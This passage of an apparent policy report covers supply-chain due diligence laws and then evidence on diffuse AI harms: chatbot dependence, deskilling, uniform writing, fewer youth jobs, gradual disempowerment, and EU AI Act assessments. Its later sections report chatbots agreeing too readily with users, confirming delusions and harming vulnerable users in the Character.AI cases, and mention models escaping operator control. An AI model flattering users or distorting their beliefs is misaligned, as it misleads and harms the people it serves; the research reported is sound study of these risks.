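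No French authority checks the plans. Campaigners made their own list of the companies that the law seemed to cover and found that 17% had published no plan, according to *Is mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence a paper tiger?* (Rouas, 2024). Many of the published plans were vague, partly because the law is vague and partly because companies fear that lawyers will use the details against them.

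Walk Free's *Beyond Compliance*, by a group that campaigns against modern slavery, compares 99 statements that companies published under the three laws.

| Share of companies that | Germany (31 companies) | France (31) | Norway (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the test on identifying risks | 61% | 58% | 78% |
| Reported any case of worker exploitation | 58% | 26% | 24% |
| Described a complaints channel open to suppliers' workers | 97% | 81% | 59% |

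The German companies were not necessarily worse employers. German law explicitly required them to report cases, and companies seem to disclose mostly what the law names. This matters for diffuse harms because none of the three laws requires a company to estimate how its prices, combined with those of other buyers, affect a factory's hours. The samples are small, so the differences between countries are rough estimates. Walk Free also assessed only what the companies had written. About three-quarters of the 99 companies mentioned a process for remedying harm, but only about eight described a remedy centred on the workers, such as compensation.

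Enforcement has been mild. According to da Graça Pires and Schönfelder, the German authority, BAFA, made 486 general checks and looked into 78 possible violations in its first year of enforcement without issuing a fine. They see this as a deliberate choice to guide companies while everyone was learning. The German government has since postponed enforcement of the reporting duty, and in November 2025 parliament had before it a bill to abolish the duty retroactively. Norway issued its first penalty in 2024, to a company that had not answered a request for information.

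### What French courts have decided

France's duty of vigilance law leaves enforcement to anyone with a legitimate interest, such as a union or a charity. They first send the company a formal notice, and if it does not comply within three months, they can go to court. *Eight Years of the Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gérard-Rodriguez, 2025) reports 30 notices and 13 lawsuits between 2017 and 2024. Courts spent most of those years on procedure, including about two years on which court should hear the cases.

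In December 2023 a court found that the postal service La Poste had not done enough to stop its subcontractors from employing undocumented workers, and an appeal court agreed in June 2025. The judges required a more precise risk map but would not tell La Poste which measures to adopt. A claim about a more diffuse harm failed in February 2025. Unions had argued that a reorganisation of the state railway, SNCF, would increase pollution by moving freight onto the roads, and that the company's plan neglected this. The court dismissed the case because the unions had not said precisely which risks the plan left out.

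The first award of damages came in March 2026, against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher, whose Turkish subsidiary had dismissed 132 workers in 2018 during a unionization campaign. The French parent's risk map covered suppliers and subcontractors but not the subsidiaries it controlled, though a 2012 audit had warned that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions. The court ruled that the incomplete map was itself a fault, as Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen explain in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*. But 72 of the 81 former workers who sued had already signed a settlement, and only six received anything, €8,000 each.

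Damages are a poor tool for harms with many causes, because French law requires a direct causal link between a company's fault and a particular person's loss. The Turkish workers could show that link, but a seamstress who works overtime to meet six brands' deadlines would struggle to show it for any one of them. A court can order a company to correct its plan without that proof, and the claimants in the main climate case asked for such orders.

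The case against TotalEnergies began with a letter to the oil company in October 2018. Campaign groups, later joined by the City of Paris, complained that the company's vigilance plan counted emissions from its own operations but left out those from customers burning its oil and gas (Scope 3 emissions). TotalEnergies replied that climate change is a global risk with many causes, so the law did not cover it. The company's total footprint is 376 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly 1% of the world's emissions, according to one of the claimants, Notre Affaire à Tous (2026).

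On 25 June 2026 the Paris Court of Justice (2026) ruled against TotalEnergies. It held that each company must act on serious risks to which its own activities contribute, although the law does not make companies answer for "all of humanity's activities on the planet since the industrial revolution". It also held that TotalEnergies could influence its customers' emissions. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that the court gave the company six months to add those emissions to its risk map, along with measures to reduce them. The court refused to order production cuts or set an emissions target, because the law leaves those choices to the company.

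TotalEnergies has appealed but must comply in the meantime, and the case returns to court on 21 January 2027, according to *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate, but Is Anyone Else?*. It was the first climate suit under the law to reach a judgment on its merits. A suit that campaigners brought in 2023 against the bank BNP Paribas over its financing of oil and gas had not reached one by then. The Simmons & Simmons tracker *French Duty of Vigilance* describes other pending cases, including one that two groups brought in March 2025 against the supermarket chain Carrefour over the tuna it sells. That suit is partly about overfishing, another harm to which many buyers contribute.

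If the ruling stands, a company in France will no longer be able to leave a harm off its risk map on the grounds that others also cause it. Carbon is an unusually easy case, however, because accountants have agreed methods for counting it, a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted, and TotalEnergies had already published its own figures, which the court used against it. Nobody has a comparable unit for measuring a brand's share of a factory's overtime.

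### The EU directive after its amendments

The EU adopted its own due diligence directive in 2024 and has since amended it twice. In April 2025 it postponed the first deadlines by a year, according to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*. A second amendment, in force since 18 March 2026, narrowed the directive's scope. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write it into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I*.

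The companies the directive covers must still identify harms to people and the environment, prevent or end them, provide remedies, consult those affected, run a complaints procedure and monitor the results. The amendments removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so a victim's right to sue depends on national law. The Paris court nevertheless held in the TotalEnergies case that the directive's remaining duties cover climate risks.

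The 2024 text also required companies to change their purchasing practices where necessary to prevent harm, which goes further than most supplier codes. But under the amended directive, companies begin with a broad survey of their operations and look closely only where harm seems most likely and most severe. This is sensible when staff are few, and it should help companies find forced labour in a particular mine or region. They are less likely to find a harm that is moderate in every factory, such as two extra hours of work a day.

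### Has due diligence reduced harm?

There is very little evidence on whether supply-chain due diligence finds harms that no single buyer causes. McCorquodale and Nolan, in *The Effectiveness of Human Rights Due Diligence*, found little research on whether due diligence prevents harm. In January 2026 the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *The World Still Awaits a Proper Evaluation of Human Rights Due Diligence*, was still asking for a study of outcomes. Most available studies measure something other than outcomes.

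The closest evidence is *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (2026), which compares companies' human rights ratings before and after France's duty of vigilance law. The ratings rose significantly, especially for companies that had started with low ones. But rating agencies mostly score policies and disclosures, and the article concludes that the improvement probably reflects better procedures more than less harm. Reinsberg and Steinert studied more than 11,000 French companies and found that the law had not reduced profits or revenue, according to the University of Glasgow's *The French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2025). This addresses businesses' fears of financial ruin, but it doesn't show whether working hours fell at suppliers in places like Dhaka. The same result would be expected if companies had changed very little.

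An outcome study would need data on working hours, wages or injuries at suppliers from before the law, and a comparison group of similar factories that sell to companies the law doesn't cover. Many factories sell to both kinds of company, which makes a clean comparison difficult.

Defenders of these laws rely on individual cases, and some are convincing. *The impact of due diligence legislation* (Schufft, 2026), based on interviews with more than 20 experts, reports that truck drivers in Germany used the German law to win a fight over wage fraud and that unions in Turkey used it to enforce their right to organise. Schufft works for Germanwatch, which wants to keep the law strong, and the examples show that the law can help but not how often it does. In most of them, the workers knew who had harmed them. In one case closer to a shared harm, German companies responded to environmental damage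 from mining in West Africa, though German industry had caused only part of that damage.

Banks have had similar successes voluntarily. FMO, a Dutch development bank, learned that drivers delivering crops to a client's processing plant in India often had to wait overnight without pay or decent shelter. After FMO raised the matter, the client provided food, shelter and sanitation. FMO also pressed for higher pay, but has not said whether the drivers got it.

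Another Dutch bank, ING, had less success with the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States, which the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe said would endanger its water and burial grounds. ING sold its loan and its shares in the parent companies and kept campaigning against the project, but the developers finished the pipeline anyway. ING later said that it would have had more influence before it made the loan. But at that stage, the environmental and social due diligence had found no warning signs.

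## Which harms from general-purpose AI are diffuse or delayed, and how well are they measured?

ING's assessors knew which pipeline they were assessing, and the people it threatened lived along its route. General-purpose AI models have no such defined group at risk. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models for homework, job applications and marriage advice, and much of the harm that worries researchers would reach them gradually. The evidence is very uneven for the five possible harms that come up repeatedly: emotional dependence on chatbots, loss of skill, more uniform writing and decisions, fewer openings for young workers, and a gradual loss of people's control over their own judgments and institutions.

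### Theories of harm that builds up

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar, argued in *Beyond the individual* (2021) that AI can cause societal harm without doing much harm to any one person. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections or trust in the courts, and each person may lose too little to have a good reason to sue. Smuha proposed remedies borrowed from environmental law, including mandatory impact assessments and public monitoring.

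*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very capable AI with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Uuk and colleagues mention Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, in which several AI risks converge. Similarly, in the invented herding district, the ninth mine looked just like the first but did far more damage because of what the others had already taken.

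The literary scholar Rob Nixon used the term "slow violence" in a 2011 book for damage, such as toxic pollution, that happens gradually and out of sight, mostly to poor people. Legal writers have since applied the term to AI, arguing that people are slowly losing the ability to understand automated decisions about them or to hold anyone responsible.

All three theories explain why a serious harm might go unnoticed, but none of them estimates how large any harm is. They are also hard to refute, because people would notice no harm whether it was hidden or absent, and only measurement can distinguish those cases.

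### Emotional dependence and harm to vulnerable users

Chatbots could harm people emotionally in two diffuse ways. A few users may become seriously dependent or come to harm in a crisis, while many more may become slightly lonelier. This loneliness would also build up over many conversations.

The best evidence on the serious cases comes from providers' own records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that would be 1.2 million people. The figure can't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or lonely people were more likely to use it heavily.

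A randomised trial can separate those explanations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. Over the two weeks, loneliness in the first group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the second. Two weeks after that group could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. Its members also reported seeing more people in person, but their mood did not change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot.

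An effect of 0.10 would move a typical person from the middle of the loneliness scale to about the 46th percentile, a change too small to notice in a friend. It could still matter across a population. If loneliness follows a bell curve and doctors worry about the loneliest 5%, this shift would push about one more person in a hundred below that line.

But the estimate is fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, and trials that detect effects much smaller than they were designed for often exaggerate them. The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt they couldn't manage without it probably never joined.

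Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of making a chatbot behave more like a friend. They altered the internal activity of an open model to make it warmer or colder, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. But the warmth had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

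Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more over the month but like it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. It appeared in 23% of participants. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and four weeks is too short to tell whether it would lead to one. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the degree of warmth that produced the most attachment, which is more worrying for the long run.

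The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who stayed heavily engaged saw other people in person less and had lower well-being. The indirect links were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers measured in-person contact and well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have gone out less and chatted more. The 63% who did not answer the second survey could also be doing better or worse than those who did.

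### What the Character.AI lawsuits made visible

None of these studies could have detected the harm Character.AI is best known for. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the service's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, and families in Texas, Colorado and New York later sued too. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. That autumn Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families, so no court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

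The harm became visible because a parent could read what the chatbot had written and a lawyer could put it before a judge. Press reports listed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describe seven later suits, filed against OpenAI in November 2025 over suicides and delusions. An adult whom a chatbot has made slightly lonelier has no such transcript to show a court and may not suspect the chatbot.

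Lawsuits can reveal serious harms but not how often they occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has a million teenage users and that one teenager in 10,000 dies by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to it. About 100 users would die each year even if the service were harmless. If it raised the risk by a tenth, there would be ten more deaths, but nobody could tell for certain from the 110 histories which ten they were. Some of the families who sued might have lost a child anyway, and others with a good claim may never have checked their child's phone. Finding the number of additional deaths would require comparing death rates between similar users and non-users, using records that companies and health authorities hold separately.

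### Loss of skill among learners and professionals

People who let a chatbot do their work may lose the ability to do it, or never acquire it. The effect is cumulative, since one delegated essay makes little difference, and often delayed, because the missing skill becomes apparent only when the chatbot is unavailable or wrong. Losing a skill is not always harmful. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of navigators who can no longer steer by the stars because they have GPS.

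The clearest experiment on learners, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot like the ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them on a later test without chatbots. A second version, which gave teacher-prepared hints and withheld the answers, improved practice even more and did not detectably lower test scores.

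The students who had learned less did not realise it, so their complaints would not have revealed the problem. But the test came at the end of the same lesson, so the experiment shows that they learned less that day but not whether they were behind a year later.

The best-known result for professionals comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. These growths usually take years to become cancer, so any resulting illness would appear long after the doctors' skill had declined.

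This study was not randomised, and the doctors were busier in the second period. Tiredness may therefore explain part of the drop. The software was a specialised image tool, so the result is only indirect evidence about general-purpose AI. A doctor who checks a screen less carefully because software is also checking it may behave differently from a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a draft. Zhao and colleagues found that the people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent two weeks later, by 0.18 standard deviations, but they did not test whether these people were more competent.

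### More uniform writing, ideas and decisions

If millions of people ask the same model for ideas, each may get a better idea than they would have had alone, while the ideas as a whole become less varied. This harm is extremely diffuse because it may leave no individual worse off. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found this pattern in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, with the biggest gains for the least creative writers, but those stories were also more alike.

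Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own culture, with or without an AI model suggesting the next words. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans.

Both experiments used short tasks set by researchers, and everyone with AI help in a given experiment used the same model. Outside a laboratory, people choose their own topics, use different tools and can ignore suggestions. The enormous amount of text that survives from before ChatGPT gives researchers an excellent baseline for this harm. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) tracked word use in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated, from the sudden rise of words that chatbots favour, that people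 had used AI on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. This measures how far AI has spread into scientific prose, but it doesn't show that the science has become less varied, since researchers may have had the same ideas as before and asked a chatbot to tidy the English.

Uniform decisions could do more damage than uniform prose. If ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one model that gives the same decision on an applicant every time, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an assessor who studied one employer would find no difference. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can collectively end up with worse hires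 by sharing one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. The proof does not show how often employers reject the same people because they share an algorithm.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Economists have much better data on young people's jobs than on loneliness or style. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They compared occupations whose tasks AI can do more easily, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap a year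 earlier.

Employers opened the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them. That makes the harm unusually hard to see. A person who loses a job knows it and may ask why, but someone who sends 200 applications and gets no offer can't tell whether AI played a part. The harm also accumulates across thousands of employers, each hiring one or two fewer beginners. Part of it could be delayed as well, if hiring fewer trainees now leads to a shortage of experienced staff in ten years, but nobody can observe that yet.

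*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total staff numbers were not clearly different at companies that used AI heavily.

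Canadian findings cast the most doubt on AI's role in falling youth employment. The Institut du Québec (2026) reported that young IT workers had lost jobs since ChatGPT appeared and that new graduates faced a very hard market, but could not establish that AI was the cause. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI.

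| | Young people in exposed occupations | Employment overall | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19% below less exposed peers, ages 22 to 25 | No widespread job loss | Not established |
| France | Larger fall in permanent hires | No clear difference at companies that use AI heavily | Not established |
| Canada | Losses among young IT workers | Youth hiring also down in less exposed occupations | Researchers doubt that AI is the main one |

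The American and French researchers both found fewer openings for beginners and no clear fall in total employment. In the American records, employment rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Researchers disagree mostly about the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates for the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They concede, however, that the exposed occupations were already on a somewhat different path before ChatGPT and that the gap shrinks when they account for education. They also concede that it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample, which contains few very small companies.

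A comparison within one country is unreliable if something else affected the same occupations at the same time. For Canada, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), a Statistics Canada paper, names the pandemic, population growth driven by immigration, and trade tensions with the United States as possible factors. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because they had too few years of data and companies were still using AI only modestly. The gap itself is well measured, at least in the United States, but AI could plausibly account for anything from a small part to most of it.

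### Gradual loss of control over judgments and institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments have to take some account of human wishes because they need human workers, voters and audiences. As AI takes over more of these roles, the paper argues, institutions will need people less and respond to them less. The harm would be cumulative and delayed, and it might be irreversible by the time anyone could prove it.

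Nobody has measured disempowerment across a whole society. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, measured individual disempowerment in particular situations, which might contribute to it. They count people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, or if their judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. For example, a person would count as disempowered if they asked a chatbot to write a public comment about clearing a forest and sent it even though it misstated their view.

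Researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading users' messages themselves. In 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300, they found a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming that relatives were spying on them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was in a severe crisis. In 0.048%, they found evidence that the user had adopted a false belief. Some people had ended relationships as a result. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it.

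The problem was more often Claude agreeing too readily with what the user already thought than Claude inventing facts, which was rare. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of a similar fault. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to others, although approval was much lower where the user had acted on Claude's words and showed regret. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse unintentionally.

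Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year. They could not say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or the kinds of people who give ratings may have changed. The main sample covers only one company's product for one week, and the study assesses each conversation separately, so a person who drifted into a delusion over fifty short chats could look fine in all of them. The 0.048% figure is therefore probably too low.

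The step from these conversations to society losing control depends on argument. Sharma and colleagues suggest one route, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams increasingly pass on judgments that aren't their own. People have always deferred to doctors, priests and newspapers, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is often harmless. It becomes harmful when the advice leaves people with a false picture or with choices they wouldn't endorse, and a transcript seldom shows whether that has happened.

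### Measured harms and argued ones

Researchers have measured part of each of the five harms, but the part that would matter most to a regulator is usually still supported only by argument.

| Harm | Measured | Still argued |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Slightly more loneliness with AI in one trial; more attachment to warm chatbots; rare crises in usage records | Lasting damage to relationships; how many deaths chatbots cause |
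| Loss of skill | Worse unaided results after a lesson, or after months of using a medical tool | A less capable generation of workers |
| Uniformity | More similar writing in experiments; AI vocabulary in published science | A narrower culture; the same mistakes across many institutions |
| Fewer openings | Fewer young people in exposed occupations | AI as the main cause; a later shortage of experienced staff |
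| Loss of control | Risky conversations, some followed by regret | Institutions that stop responding to people |

### Are these harms small, temporary or outweighed?

Sceptics can point to many of the same studies. Two weeks without AI did not improve people's moods, and a month with a friendly chatbot did not change their health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another randomised trial, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely over a week. If the harms were large, some of these studies should have found them.

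The results make a large average effect on ordinary adults over a few weeks unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about delayed harm, since the longest trial lasted four weeks. In the one trial with a later follow-up, the effect on loneliness was, if anything, larger by then, although only 442 of the 625 participants responded. An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. A trial with 2,000 participants would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

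Some harms may also be temporary. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbots' advantage in how engaging people found them shrank by 62% over the month, but people's attachment to them kept growing. Schools may switch to tutoring software that withholds answers, and employers may learn to use beginners differently. But a graduate who spends three years outside a profession may not make up the lost time, even if hiring recovers.

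Whether the benefits outweigh the harms is harder to settle, because the two often fall on different people. In the American payroll records, employment grew by 11% among 35- to 40-year-olds but fell by 2% among 22- to 25-year-olds, who don't benefit from the older workers' gains. The comparison is fairer when the same person gets both, as with the least creative storywriters, who probably came out ahead. Mining companies similarly argued that jobs outweighed polluted water, and their job forecasts could at least be checked against the payroll. Nobody has yet measured a chatbot's benefits and its harms to users in the same units.

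## What do current assessments of general-purpose AI look at?

An assessor could look for loneliness, lost skills or fewer jobs before a company releases an AI model, but few rules require it. The European Union places separate duties on organisations that use AI in sensitive areas, developers of the most capable models and very large online platforms. Organisations anywhere can follow voluntary methods from the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, or ISO, the international standards organisation. In the United States, the federal government can get access to some models before release.

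| Instrument | Who assesses | When | Who receives the result | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | National regulator | A summary, from public authorities only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Before release and afterwards, since 2 August 2025 | The EU's AI Office | At most a summary |
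| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Every year, and before launching critical features | European Commission | A report, with some deletions |
| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Anyone who chooses to | Before use, with later reviews | Whoever ordered it | No requirement |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Anyone who chooses to | At points the organisation sets | The organisation itself | No requirement |
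| US access framework (2026) | Federal government, with the developer's cooperation | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | Nothing so far |

### Organisations that use AI

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, policing and decisions about welfare benefits. *Article 27* requires the organisations in the first row of the table to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, unless it is for use in critical infrastructure. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system. They must also set out which groups it is likely to affect "in the specific context", the risks to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products comply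 with EU law.

Article 27 does not require most private employers to carry out an impact assessment. Suppose the ten employers in the earlier example, who all rely on one hiring model, are nine private companies and a city council. Only the council must carry out an assessment, and it has to consider only its own applicants. The provider of the hiring tool has separate duties to manage the tool's risks, but Article 27 does not require anyone to find out whether all ten employers reject the same good candidates.

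The assessment can also miss delayed harms. An organisation must describe the period during which it will use the system, which may be much shorter than the time over which the effects appear. A bank that plans to use a credit model for three years could complete its assessment without considering how repeated refusals affect a family over ten years. The bank must update the assessment if a required element changes, but it decides for itself whether one has.

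None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed in July, postponed Article 27 by 16 months from its original date of 2 August 2026. The EU had asked two standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a later one. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

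The amendments also exempt high-risk systems that are already on the market on 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason to rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline, and *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law, warns that they probably will. The delay may still produce better assessments if the guidance arrives in time. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, already offers public authorities a five-phase method. The Commission also planned to issue guidelines with a template during 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

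### Developers of the most capable models

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks "at Union level", report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 basic calculations to train it. Enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026.

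A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the provider identifies the risks that a model may pose, writes scenarios of how each could come about, and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

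Before release, the company sends a report on all this to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The company has to publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive details. It doesn't have to publish anything about a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, an earlier one. Outsiders therefore can't easily check which harms a company considered and dismissed.

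A company gains a legal presumption that it complies with the Act only by meeting a formal European standard, not by signing the Code. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

### Four compulsory risks and a longer list

Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
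- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

The company must also list other possible risks, using examples from the Code, and decide which are systemic. Some of those examples resemble the diffuse and delayed harms that researchers have studied.

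| Harm | Closest example in the Code | Must every signatory assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Public mental health | No, only consider it |
| Loss of skill | None | No |
| More uniform writing and decisions | None | No |
| Fewer openings for young workers | Economic security, on a broad reading | No, only consider it |
| Gradual loss of control over judgments and institutions | Democratic processes; concentration of power | Only if it involves harmful manipulation |

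The "loss of control" risk that assessments must cover concerns a model that escapes its operators. It does not cover gradual loss of control, in which people keep full technical control of every model but increasingly let AI make their decisions. The harmful manipulation category comes closer to covering this, but it requires strategic distortion. When Sharma and colleagues examined Claude's conversations, the usual problem was that the chatbot agreed too readily with its user, which nobody had planned.

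The Code also sets stricter rules for the four compulsory risks. For each one, a company must define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. This works for cyberattacks, since testers can check whether a model can break into a particular kind of system. It is hard to see an equivalent for loneliness, which depends on who uses the chatbot and for how long. The Code allows for this by letting companies use other criteria for risks outside the four. It also accepts a purely verbal estimate such as "moderate", which nobody could check against later figures.

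The Code's time horizon is short. At least once a year, a company must review whether its safety framework is still adequate, considering how it expects people to use its models over the next 12 months. A shortage of experienced lawyers in 2036 would fall well outside that period. Companies may look further ahead. The Code suggests forecasts, surveys and community consultations as sources of information, but it lets companies choose their methods.

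### Does a slow harm count as systemic?

The Act's definition of systemic risk may exclude many diffuse harms before anyone consults the list. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but a chatbot can make a lonely person more dependent on it without such capabilities. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, altering an open model to sound warmer was enough to increase attachment. A company could reasonably argue that emotional dependence is a real harm but not a systemic risk under the Act.

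The opposite reading has some support. The definition also mentions models' reach and their effects on public health, and the Code tells companies to consider how many people use a model. The Code gives extra weight to risks that compound or are hard to reverse, which would give slow harms more weight. But it also gives extra weight to risks that materialise quickly and to those that a few actors can trigger, and a harm that builds up across millions of ordinary conversations has neither feature.

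The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter favoured the narrower reading. In a statement published with the chapter, they asked the Commission to make clear that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had assumed the duties would cover about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

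Focusing on the most capable models makes sense for a small regulator. A biological weapon made with a model's help could kill thousands of people before anyone could respond, while a slight rise in loneliness leaves time to react. Developers also have more control over what a model can do than over how people use it. But a less capable model may get no assessment at all, even if it is widely used. In a hypothetical case, twelve companies each run a companion app built on small models well below the training threshold, and each app has 5 million European users, for a total of 60 million. Article 55 of the AI Act would not apply to the models, Article 27 would not apply to the companies, and no app would reach the 45 million users at which the Digital Services Act requires a yearly assessment.

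### Large online platforms

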